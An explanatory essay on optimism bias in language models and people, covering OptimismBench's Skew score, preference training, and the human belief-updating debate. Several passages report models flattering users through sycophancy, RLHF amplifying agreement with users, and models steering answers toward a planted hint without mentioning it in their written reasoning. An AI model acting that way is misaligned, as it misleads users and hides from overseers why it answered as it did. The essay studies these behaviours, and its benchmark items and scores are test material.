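# Optimism Bias in Language Models: Motivated Reasoning or a Product of Training?

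## Optimism bias, motivated reasoning and the training of language models

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes or underestimate the chance of bad ones. Psychologists first described it in people and still disagree about whether wishing for an outcome contributes to it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often show a similar bias when asked about a business, an exam or a research plan. Researchers have proposed several causes for the bias in models, only some of which involve anything like wanting a good result.

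Suppose someone describes a clothing shop that is about to open and asks a model how likely it is to be trading in five years. The model answers 75%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 58.3% of retail establishments that were new in March 2013 were still operating five years later, so the model's estimate is about 17 points above the survival rate for comparable shops. The five-year rate for new businesses of every kind is a little lower, at 51.6% for those that opened in the year to March 2019 (Axios, 2025).

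One estimate of 75% is weak evidence of bias, since this particular shop may have an experienced owner and a cheap lease. Bias shows up across many estimates. If a model's estimates for a hundred ordinary shops average 75% and 58 of the shops survive, the estimates are too high. *Startup Success Forecasting Framework (SSFF)* reports a similar result for young companies. Only 10% of the companies in its data succeeded, and language models used on their own predicted success far too often.

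Optimism can also be measured without survival rates. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used a scenario much like the shop, in which the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store considers selling online. Because the scenario has no known outcome, they asked each model separately for the percentage chance of success and of failure. Their score, Skew, is the sum of the two estimates minus 100, and a positive value counts as optimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores. When a scenario stated the base rate outright, every model repeated it and Skew fell to zero, but copying a number from the question is a weak test of judgement.

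Two other faults can produce the same 75%. One is overconfidence, which means stating more certainty in an answer than its accuracy warrants, whether the answer is good news or bad. An overconfident model might turn a true 58% into 75%, but it would also turn a true 40% into 20%, because it exaggerates whichever way it already leans. An optimistic model would raise both numbers. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes an experiment in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at trivia, at forecasting American football games and Academy Awards, and at a picture-guessing game. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do. This result is hard to classify as overconfidence or optimism, because a high score is also good news for the one predicting it.

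Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. If the hopeful owner asks about the shop, the model's estimate of 75% may be flattery. One test is to have a doubtful landlord ask about the same shop. The estimate should drop if the model is sycophantic and stay the same if it is merely optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama ran a weaker version of this test, changing the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" to a close friend, and the effect was under two points. This counts against simple flattery, but changing the person in the scenario does not tell a model what the user hopes to hear.

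### What makes reasoning motivated

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants it, not because the evidence favours it. The classic account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). She defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about how a piece of reasoning turns out. By this definition, a bank deciding whether to lend to the shop is motivated because it wants the right number, whatever it is, and the owner is motivated because he or she wants a high one. Kunda calls the owner's kind of goal directional, and from here on "motivated reasoning" refers only to reasoning with directional goals.

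On her account, both goals work by affecting which beliefs and mental strategies a person uses. Someone who wants to be accurate picks the strategies that seem most appropriate. In experiments she reviews, people who expected others to evaluate their judgements or ask for a justification relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Wanting to be right does not always help, because a person may not have a better method. Someone with a directional goal searches memory for whatever supports the desired answer. The owner recalls the friend whose shop did well and finds reasons why her own street is a good one. She does not notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different answer.

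Kunda argues that motivated reasoning has a limit, because people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer and give up the conclusion they want when they cannot. For example, a business owner whose rent exceeds her takings will probably have to admit it. Motivated reasoning should therefore affect conclusions most where the evidence is ambiguous, which is also where a model has no base rate to copy.

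A hopeful answer can come from reasoning that isn't driven by hope. In the 1970s, critics in psychology showed that they could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without motives. People might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. A shop owner who has only met successful shopkeepers will overrate her chances even if she would rather be doing something else. Similarly, a model that takes a founder's description of a company at face value will overrate the company's chances.

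*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research and asked whether the planned experiments could properly test the idea. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the proposals that human reviewers had scored as weak. In one case GPT-5.4 noted that the plan didn't measure efficiency, which was part of the central claim, but still rated it as sound. In a person, that might look like explaining away an inconvenient fact. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models may instead give too much weight to familiar benchmarks and baselines, or take "sound" to mean only "not fundamentally flawed".

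In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. If a model chose B only when the hint favoured B, they labelled its reasoning "motivated". If it chose B either way, they labelled it "aligned". The final answer is B in both cases, and the written reasoning often doesn't mention the hint, so an experimenter has to look beyond the answer to tell them apart. The experiment shows clearly that the same answer can have two different causes. But "motivated" overstates what happened, since some of the hints were just a letter in a metadata tag, and there is no obvious sense in which the model, or anyone else, wanted B to be true.

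The stricter meaning requires a change in desirability, that is, in how good or bad an outcome would be for a given person, character or model, while the evidence stays the same. Even this is harder to arrange with models than with people. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political experiments and found no strong match with the human results. One of the four experiments created a directional goal by telling participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and two others did so partly by presenting the issue as one that polarized the parties. The mismatch may mean that models do not reason this way, or only that these materials gave them no motive, since a model with no party has no affiliation to justify and no side to take. Kunda deliberately left open how a motive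 is represented in the mind, and her definition does not specify what would count as one in a neural network.

### How a chat model comes about

The other explanations depend on how developers build a chat model. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual order of the steps, which the question about the shop can illustrate.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail an open model family that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A pretrained model has learned what people tend to write about new shops, for example, and its training rewarded it for predicting those words well whether or not they were accurate.

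All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from example requests paired with good responses, and it is scored only on predicting the responses. This teaches it to treat a question about the shop as something to answer. If the people or models that wrote the examples tended to sound encouraging, it can learn to do the same.

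Preference training comes next, using requests with two responses each, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chat model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs directly (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). A rater comparing a warm answer that ends with an estimate of 75% and a gloomier one that ends with 58% has no quick way to check which is closer to the truth, and may well prefer the warm one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows formally how a similar bias, towards agreeing with the user, can pass from people's choices into the learned reward and grow when a model is trained against that reward.

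Some developers add another round of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule, rather than a reward model, checks the answer. This works for arithmetic and code, but it is less useful for predicting whether a new shop will succeed, because the outcome isn't known yet.

A chat model starts out as a pretrained model, so researchers can compare the two. Because both have the same architecture and learned from the same pretraining text, any difference in their estimates for the same shop under the same test comes from post-training. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven such pairs and found that the direction of the change depended on the model family.

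The comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole, so it can't show whether a difference came from instruction tuning, preference training or both. Separating them requires copies of the model saved between the stages, which Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3. The "before" model may also have already been trained on instruction data. The Olmo 3 developers, like some others, deliberately included it in midtraining, a late part of pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers continued training from a single checkpoint in two ways that differed only in whether 7% of the data was instruction data. The version with instruction data scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A similarly small share could plausibly also affect how hopeful a model sounds.

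Chan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a pretrained model continues text, and the most likely continuation may not be an attempt at the right answer. Textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain mistakes, and a model can reproduce that pattern. When a pretrained model completes a sentence about the shop with "75%", it may be estimating the shop's chances or only producing the sort of number that tends to come next. I still think optimism at this stage is informative because it shows what the model was like before post-training, but it is weak evidence about what the model "believes".

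### Four explanations

Some researchers study learning over time instead of single estimates. Asymmetric updating means changing a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news, or the reverse. If a model raises its estimate for the shop by ten points after a busy weekend but lowers it by only four after an equally informative quiet one, it will drift towards optimism even if it started out accurate. One of the four explanations below starts from this pattern.

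The model may have something like a motive, meaning an internal state that favours certain outcomes and steers its reasoning towards them. If so, its estimate for the shop should rise as success becomes more desirable to the model, or to someone whose wishes it has adopted, even if the evidence stays the same.

Preference training may produce the bias, because raters and reward models give encouraging answers higher scores. The model would then give 75% because similar answers scored well in training, without necessarily wanting the shop to succeed.

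The bias may come from the pretraining text, if people write more about shops that thrived than ones that closed and write hopefully about their plans. A model that predicts such text well will reproduce the slant.

Finally, asymmetric updating may be a good way to learn, since in some tasks a learner that gives more weight to good news than to bad collects more reward. Training that favours high reward could then favour the asymmetry, although that alone would not explain an inflated estimate for a shop.

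These explanations can be true together. For example, preference training could strengthen a slant that was already in the training text. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. "Changing the reward" means changing which responses earn high scores in post-training or, for the learning rule, changing the rewards the task gives.

| Explanation | Is the bias there before post-training? | Does it grow when the outcome matters to someone? | Would changing the reward remove it? |
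|---|---|---|---|
| Something like a motive | Possibly; it depends on when the motive forms | Yes, if the model shares that person's wishes | Only if the change also removed the motive |
| Preference training | No, or only weakly | Only if raters favoured reassurance in such cases | Yes, if training under the new reward went far enough |
| Pretraining text | Yes | Only where people write more hopefully about such cases | Not at the source, though new training could mask it |
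| A learning rule that earns more reward | Only if pretraining already favoured the rule | Only if it changes the learner's own rewards | Yes, if the asymmetry stopped paying and the model could adapt |

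## Whether optimism bias in people is motivated

People tend to expect a better future for themselves than for others like them. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how much their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Overall, the students rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Any one student could have been right, since some are healthier or better connected than others, but accurate answers from a whole class would average out to no difference.

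A few psychologists doubt that Weinstein's method detects a bias, and others accept that the bias exists but doubt that wishes cause it. The dispute matters for language models because calling their optimism humanlike suggests that it is motivated only if the human bias is motivated.

### The belief-updating task

Weinstein's students compared themselves with others only once, so his study doesn't explain how hopeful beliefs survive years of contrary evidence. Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, and her colleagues proposed that people learn less from bad news than from good. In their belief-updating task, a participant estimates her chance of suffering some misfortune, sees how often it happens to people in similar circumstances, and later estimates her chance again. A rate below her first estimate counts as good news, and a rate above it counts as bad news. The experimenters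 then measure how far her estimate moved towards the rate.

Suppose she first puts her chance of ever being burgled at 40%. She learns that the rate is 30% and lowers her estimate to 32%, an update of 8 points. She puts her chance of being in a car accident at 20%, learns that this rate is also 30%, and raises her estimate only to 24%. Both first estimates were off by 10 points, but her update was twice as large after the good news. She may have a good reason for each answer, such as new locks or a short commute, so the experimenters average the updates over dozens of events and subtract the bad-news average from the good-news average.

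Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, ran the task with 32 people and 80 misfortunes. They left out very rare and very common misfortunes and accepted only estimates between 3% and 77%, so that people had about as much room to guess too high as too low. In half of the trials, they asked for the chance that the misfortune would not happen, to control for any difference in how people handle high and low numbers. Participants still changed their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad.

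### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, attacked the older, comparative method. They showed that unbiased people can give answers that look optimistic for purely statistical reasons. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain the problem with an imaginary group of people who know their own futures. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. A researcher asks everyone in the group to compare their risk with the average person's on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% who will get the disease answer +3. The other 94% have no risk at all, against an average of 6%, and modestly answer −1. The group's mean is then

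0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

A researcher would normally read a negative mean as optimism, even though nobody in the group has made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the unlucky 6% would have to give a number above 15 on a scale that stops at 3.

Small samples make this worse. A sample of 100 will often include fewer than six future patients, and with five the mean falls to −0.80. Another problem is that people who don't know their futures have to guess, and guesses about rare events tend to be too high because there is more room to err upwards than downwards. Most people then see fewer warning signs in their own lives than the inflated average would lead them to expect, so they reasonably place themselves below it.

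This explanation depends on the event being rare. If people with accurate estimates look optimistic about rare misfortunes, they should look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people won't experience one. Real optimism should raise people's estimates of their chances of good events, whether or not the events are rare. Weinstein's good events included owning a home and living past eighty, which are fairly common, so his results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

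Harris and colleagues repeated his study with 102 female students at Cardiff University and added rarer good events, such as living past ninety. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students rated their own chances as below average for both the bad events (−0.32) and the good ones (−0.46). They thought themselves especially unlikely to marry a millionaire. The students' estimates of an event's frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, and their ratings of its desirability explained nothing further. An earlier study had found that desirability still mattered after a similar analysis, but it used desirability ratings from different people. I think the Cardiff result is strong evidence against relying on the comparative method, although it comes from a single group of students.

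Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) made a similar case against the belief-updating task in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*. Their standard for rational updating was Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The task gives participants the average risk and asks about their own, so a rational participant has to combine the new average with what she knows about herself. If she believes her odds are half the average person's, she should halve the odds implied by the published rate.

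Someone might think that her chance of being robbed is 10% and that the average person's is 40%, then learn that the average is really 30%. The original task counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than her own 10%, but for her it is good news because robbery is rarer than she thought. She had put her own odds at 1 to 9 and the average person's at 2 to 3, so hers were a sixth of the average. Keeping that ratio with the true average of 30% gives her a new estimate of 6.7%. Her reasoning is correct, but the task records it as a 3.3-point move in the wrong direction after bad news.

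Sorting the news correctly doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a woman's odds of any misfortune are half the average, and she learns that the average risk of each of two misfortunes is 30%. She had thought the average was 40% for one, which put her own risk at 25%, and 20% for the other, which put hers at 11.1%. Her estimate for both should now be 17.6%, so it falls 7.4 points after the good news and rises 6.5 after the bad, although she was wrong about both averages by ten points. If her odds were twice the average instead, her estimates would move 11.0 points after the good news and 12.8 after the bad, and she would look pessimistic.

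Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They also concluded that no robust test for it existed yet, which limits how much their null results can prove.

### Whether the asymmetry survives

Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), beginning with the misclassified trials. Two earlier experiments, including their own from 2014, had asked participants to estimate the average risk. When the researchers defined good and bad news by those estimates, participants still updated more after good news.

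Garrett and Sharot's next test used Bayes' rule. Shah and colleagues had simulated people who mostly thought themselves safer than average, putting their own odds at about 0.7 times the average person's. In Garrett and Sharot's data the mean ratio was 1.12, not significantly different from 1, and at a ratio of 1 a Bayesian would update equally after good and bad news. Their participants updated less than a Bayesian would, and the shortfall was larger after bad news than after good.

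Garrett and Sharot then turned to good events, where Shah and colleagues had found larger updates after bad news. They attributed this result to the choice of events, most of which had low base rates. To see why, suppose that the true rate is 30% and that people guess at random between 0% and 100%. Those who guess too high are off by 35 points on average, and those who guess too low by only 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the truth, the high guessers move down 17.5 points and the low guessers move up 7.5. Moving down is a response to good news if the event is a burglary but to bad news if it is a promotion, so the same people look optimistic about burglaries and pessimistic about promotions. Garrett and Sharot simulated random guessers with the base rates that Shah and colleagues had used, and this reversal appeared in all 1,000 runs.

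For a fairer test, they surveyed young adults in the United States about which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and picked 54 good and bad events whose rates centred on 50%. They then gave the task to 142 other people. For bad events, the average update was 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For good events, the averages were 8.71 and 7.79. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for good events was less than one point, so most of the evidence still comes from bad events. The experiment also didn't ask participants what they thought the average was, so it can't rule out misclassified trials on its own.

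*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017) dealt with more of these problems at once. Its 27 participants estimated the average risk and their own risk of 80 misfortunes. All the figures stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. The researchers secretly made up the base rates, so they could randomly choose which events brought good news and make the errors nearly equal in size, at 13 to 14 points.

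| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | 7.53 points | 6.45 points |
| What Bayes' rule required | 11.04 points | 11.97 points |

A purely Bayesian participant would therefore have looked slightly pessimistic in this experiment, while the real ones looked optimistic. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also fitted a simpler formula, which described the answers better than their Bayesian models did:

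update = learning rate × error × (1 − personal difference).

The personal difference is 0 if someone considers herself average and 1 if she considers herself as unlike the average as the scale allows. The learning rate was 0.81 for good news and 0.69 for bad news. This is good evidence that the asymmetry is more than an artefact of the scale, although 27 people is a small sample.

They concluded by elimination that a motive was at work. They had controlled for the size of the error, prior beliefs and what participants knew about themselves, and the asymmetry remained. They didn't vary how much participants wanted a given outcome. They also cite brain research, including an experiment with L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels. According to Shah (2012), in *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*, Sharot and colleagues found that the drug increased the bias and proposed that it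 did so by weakening the response to bad news. Dopamine is involved in learning as well as wanting, so this finding doesn't settle the question either.

Participants revised their estimates much less than Bayes' rule required in both directions. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also reports widespread conservatism of this kind. Distrust may be part of the reason, since 60% of Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants said some of the invented figures seemed odd.

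### Events that nobody cares about

When a study asks only about misfortunes, good news always means lowering an estimate, and people might just find that easier than raising one. Neutral events can test this, because a lower probability is then neither good nor bad news. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reported in *Optimism where there is none* that people did update more when neutral events turned out to be less likely than they had thought than when they turned out to be more likely. If so, wishful thinking isn't needed to explain the same asymmetry for burglaries and illnesses.

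In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) objected that the base rates in those experiments averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which produces the asymmetry even in random guessers. Participants also had only about seven neutral trials in each direction. When Garrett and Sharot pooled all four of Burton's experiments, three of the four supplementary analyses fell just short of statistical significance and the fourth clearly reached it.

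They then ran their own experiment with 100 people and 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The base rates ranged from 10% to 70%, centred on the middle of the permitted scale. For events that participants rated as neutral, the main analysis showed no difference between upward and downward updates. A regression also showed no difference, but one of the two Bayesian measures showed the asymmetry that Burton and colleagues had reported, while the other and a learning model showed the opposite asymmetry.

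So the asymmetry for neutral events looks fragile, and skewed base rates could explain it. This strengthens the case for a real bias in the original task. The case would be stronger still if Garrett and Sharot had compared neutral events with bad ones in the same experiment, using the same base rates, but they analysed only the neutral ones. Each side has mostly tested the other's claims with its own version of the task. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias* suggested in response to the 2016 paper that the two sides run an experiment together, which still seems the best way to settle this part of the dispute.

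### Explanations that need no wish

Even if the bias is real, it may not be motivated. *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism* proposes that people making Weinstein's comparisons think about their own chances and neglect everyone else's. A student who knows that she will probably own a home one day rates herself above average because she overlooks that most of her classmates will too. This explanation predicts optimism about common good events and rare bad ones, and pessimism about rare good events and common bad ones. Harris and Hahn's statistical argument makes much the same predictions, so the two are hard to tell apart.

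People may also start out with hopeful expectations and then learn normally. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014) tested this with abstract patterns that led to a full or an empty treasure chest. Their 51 participants saw each pattern about four times and then chose between it and a square with a stated chance of reward. People who scored as more optimistic on a questionnaire acted as though the patterns led to a reward more often.

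In Bayesian terms, such a person has a hopeful prior, meaning a hopeful belief held before seeing the evidence. Suppose she starts as if she had already seen three full chests and two empty ones, an expected rate of 60%. After she opens four real chests and finds two full, her estimate is 5 out of 9, or 56%. After a hundred, with fifty full, it is 50.5%. Her optimism shrinks at the rate Bayes' rule prescribes, and she never treats a full chest as better evidence than an empty one.

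The results were consistent with this. When a second group saw each pattern about ten times, in blocks, the link between the questionnaire and the choices disappeared. Optimism scores were also unrelated to how fast people learned from outcomes that were better or worse than expected. But the average participant in the first experiment initially expected a rate of 42%, which is slightly pessimistic. The experiment therefore does more to explain why some people are more hopeful than others than why people in general would be too hopeful. There was also no link between the questionnaire and the choices when the patterns led to losses, whereas most events in the belief-updating task are misfortunes.

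A prior of this kind doesn't produce asymmetric updating by itself. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) simulated agents that do update asymmetrically, using a framework that treats perception, learning and action as inference from an internal model of the world. Each agent had some degree of belief that it was in a favourable situation, in which it treated good outcomes as more probable and good news as more informative. Agents whose belief was set at 0.9 updated much more after good news than after bad news, roughly as healthy people had done in an earlier experiment. Those at 0.5 resembled patients with depression, and more pessimistic agents learned more from bad news.

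In this framework, an agent's preferences affect which actions it chooses. The simulated belief-updating task involved no actions, so the asymmetry came entirely from the agents' beliefs about how the world works. This shows that a wish isn't necessary for the asymmetry, but because Fisher and colleagues picked the settings that best reproduced the human results, the simulation can't rule out that people have one. Experiments with slot-machine-like choices also suggest that a wish isn't necessary, because people often learn more from better-than-expected outcomes even when the options are meaningless symbols.

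Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue in *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* that wishes can influence a person's beliefs even when she updates rationally. Adopting a goal, they say, gives her feelings that she can treat as evidence, and these feelings tend to support the conclusion she wants. Two people with the same starting beliefs but opposite goals can then see the same facts, follow Bayes' rule, and reach opposite conclusions. If they are right, evidence that someone updates like a Bayesian doesn't show that her wishes played no part.

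### Updating during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether the bias changes when life gets worse. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 people in France who did the task in October 2019 or June 2022 with 65 who did it during the first lockdown or in May 2021. Everyone judged 40 misfortunes. The bias was present before the pandemic, faded during it and had returned by June 2022. It faded mainly because people updated their beliefs less after good news; their updates after bad news did not differ significantly. Twenty-eight people from the 2019 group repeated the task during the first lockdown, and their bias shrank too.

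The researchers used the same scale and range of base rates throughout and controlled for the size of people's errors, which makes it hard to explain the whole bias as an artefact of the scale. But participants did the task in a laboratory outside the pandemic and online during it, including the 28 people who took part in both periods, so some of the change could be due to the setting.

The findings also fit more than one explanation. Frightened people presumably want reassurance more than usual, so a simple motive might have strengthened the bias. But stress could weaken whatever process protects hopeful beliefs. Months of alarming news could also have made people expect the worst, as Fisher and colleagues' simulated agents do when they experience many bad events. Khalid and colleagues didn't measure stress or anxiety during the task, so they couldn't test these possibilities directly.

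### The signs of a motive

If optimism bias is motivated, it should show signs that a statistical artefact or an optimistic prior would not produce. Psychologists check whether the bias tracks how desirable an outcome is, is stronger for oneself than for others, grows when the evidence is ambiguous and responds to incentives for accuracy. Researchers can look for the same signs in language models.

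Desirability is the most direct of these. *Priors and desires* gives the example of someone deciding whether to have a picnic. The weather affects her only if she goes, so an optimist who chooses the picnic should become more hopeful about the weather than if she had stayed at home, even though her evidence is the same.

The updating experiments give moderate support to the view that optimism bias is motivated, because Garrett and Sharot found a bias towards good news for both good and bad events and little sign of one for neutral events. Experiments on single estimates are evidence against it. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people saw a grid of cells representing apples and judged how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick a bad one. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were merely sour, even though the grids showed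 the same proportions. Making the outcome worse had therefore made it seem more likely, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. Harris and colleagues found a similar effect in two of their own experiments.

The evidence on whether people are more biased about themselves than about others is also divided. In their 2014 experiment, Garrett and Sharot asked participants to update their estimates of both their own risk and the average person's. Participants' bias about their own risk remained under every statistical control. Their bias about the average person's risk disappeared once the researchers defined good news relative to participants' beliefs about the average and controlled for differences such as the number of good-news trials. A self-serving motive would produce this pattern, but finding a bias in one case and not the other is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference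 between them.

Harris and colleagues showed 95 students grids of hospital beds, some of them contaminated with an often fatal virus. Half of the students estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. The two groups' estimates didn't differ significantly, though students saw slightly more risk for themselves than for Sarah. But the proportion of contaminated beds was plain to see, and on Kunda's account motives have little effect on judgment when the evidence is that clear. People also judge other individuals to be at lower risk than their peers, according to *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism*. Some of the apparent favouritism towards oneself may therefore come from comparing any one person with a group.

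Some evidence links optimism bias to ambiguity, but it is weak evidence that the bias is motivated. In the treasure-chest experiments, hopeful people overestimated the rewards after about four observations but not after ten. Kunda's account predicts this pattern, but an ordinary Bayesian prior would also produce it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary how much people want an outcome and test whether this affects their estimates more when they have little evidence.

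Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to resist what they would like to believe. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 students noisy feedback on how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others. The students earned the most by reporting their beliefs honestly, and they knew how reliable the feedback was, so the researchers could compare their reports with a clear Bayesian answer. The students still gave more weight to positive feedback than to negative. This is some of the best evidence that asymmetric updating is real, since it doesn't depend on rare diseases or on what people know about their own lives. It is weaker evidence about why it happens, because a strong wish and an unmotivated habit could both persist despite the payment. The payment scheme also applied to all the students, so the experiment can't show whether they would have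 been more biased without it.

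## How optimism in language models is measured and what the scores mean

Psychologists usually measure optimism by asking people about their own lives. A language model has no career or health of its own, so researchers ask it about other people's prospects. They then compare its answers with what actually happened or, as in OptimismBench, with the model's other answers.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama published OptimismBench in July 2026. It contains 60 short scenarios about studying, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one of them, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model receives two separate questions, one about how likely the student is to pass and the other about how likely the student is not to pass. It answers each with a whole number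 from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning.

The scenarios give no base rates, and a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%. The models are instructed to answer as an outside observer and to estimate the probability regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad. Each model answers each question five or ten times. A model's Skew is the sum of its two estimates minus 100, averaged over all the scenarios.

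| Model | Developer | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
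| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

Cho and Koshiyama count the two models with negative scores as pessimistic. All 16 scores differ significantly from zero, with a margin of error of two or three points. Smaller models scored 2.9 points higher than larger ones on average, although Mistral's smaller model scored lower than its larger one.

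The scores were also stable. In the models that Cho and Koshiyama retested, rewriting the instructions never changed the sign of a score, and making the sampling more random moved the score by less than a point. They then added a sentence of good or bad news to the scenarios, such as that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. Good news raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10, but GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative.

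Every model scored zero on 15 control items with known probabilities, such as drawing a heart from a pack of cards. Whatever Skew measures, it appears only when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the table describes an earlier generation.

### What Skew measures

Suppose 58% of shops like the one about to open survive for five years. The correct estimates are then 58% for survival and 42% for closure. The table shows how models with different tendencies would score.

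| Habit | Estimate for survival | Estimate for closure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 58% | 42% | 0 |
| Optimistic | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Overestimates whatever the question names | 66% | 50% | +16 |
| Underestimates whatever the question names | 50% | 34% | −16 |

The optimist and the pessimist both score zero. The correct estimates for success and failure always add up to 100, so Skew is simply the sum of the model's two errors:

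Skew = error in the success estimate + error in the failure estimate.

An optimist's errors on the two questions have opposite signs. The optimist in the table is 17 points too high on survival and 17 points too low on closure, so the errors cancel. Skew therefore misses optimism when the two errors are the same size, but it does detect a tendency to go too high, or too low, on both questions.

Skew can't show a preference for good outcomes, because it stays the same if the estimates for success and failure are swapped. A model that gives success a 72% chance and failure a 20% chance scores −8, and it would score the same with the two numbers reversed.

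The first of those pairs comes from Cho and Koshiyama, who give it as an example of GPT-5.4's answers about the student's exam and call it pessimistic because it scores −8. But GPT-5.4's answers implied that the student would probably pass. Answers of 90% and 10% would have received a perfect score of zero, even with no good reason for such confidence.

A positive score can be read as optimism or as pessimism. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success when asked about success, and a 30% chance of failure when asked about failure. The second answer implies a 70% chance of success, so asking about success seems to raise the estimate of success by 10 points. But the first answer implies a 20% chance of failure, so asking about failure seems to raise the estimate of failure by the same amount.

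Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this. They say that Skew measures internal consistency and describe GPT-5.4-mini's score as inflation of both outcomes "rather than directional optimism", but they still count the model among the fourteen optimistic ones.

For six models, they report how far the average estimates for good and bad outcomes were from 50, from which the estimates can be calculated. These figures come from a pilot with five runs per question, so some scores differ slightly from those above.

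| Model | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Skew | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −7.5 |

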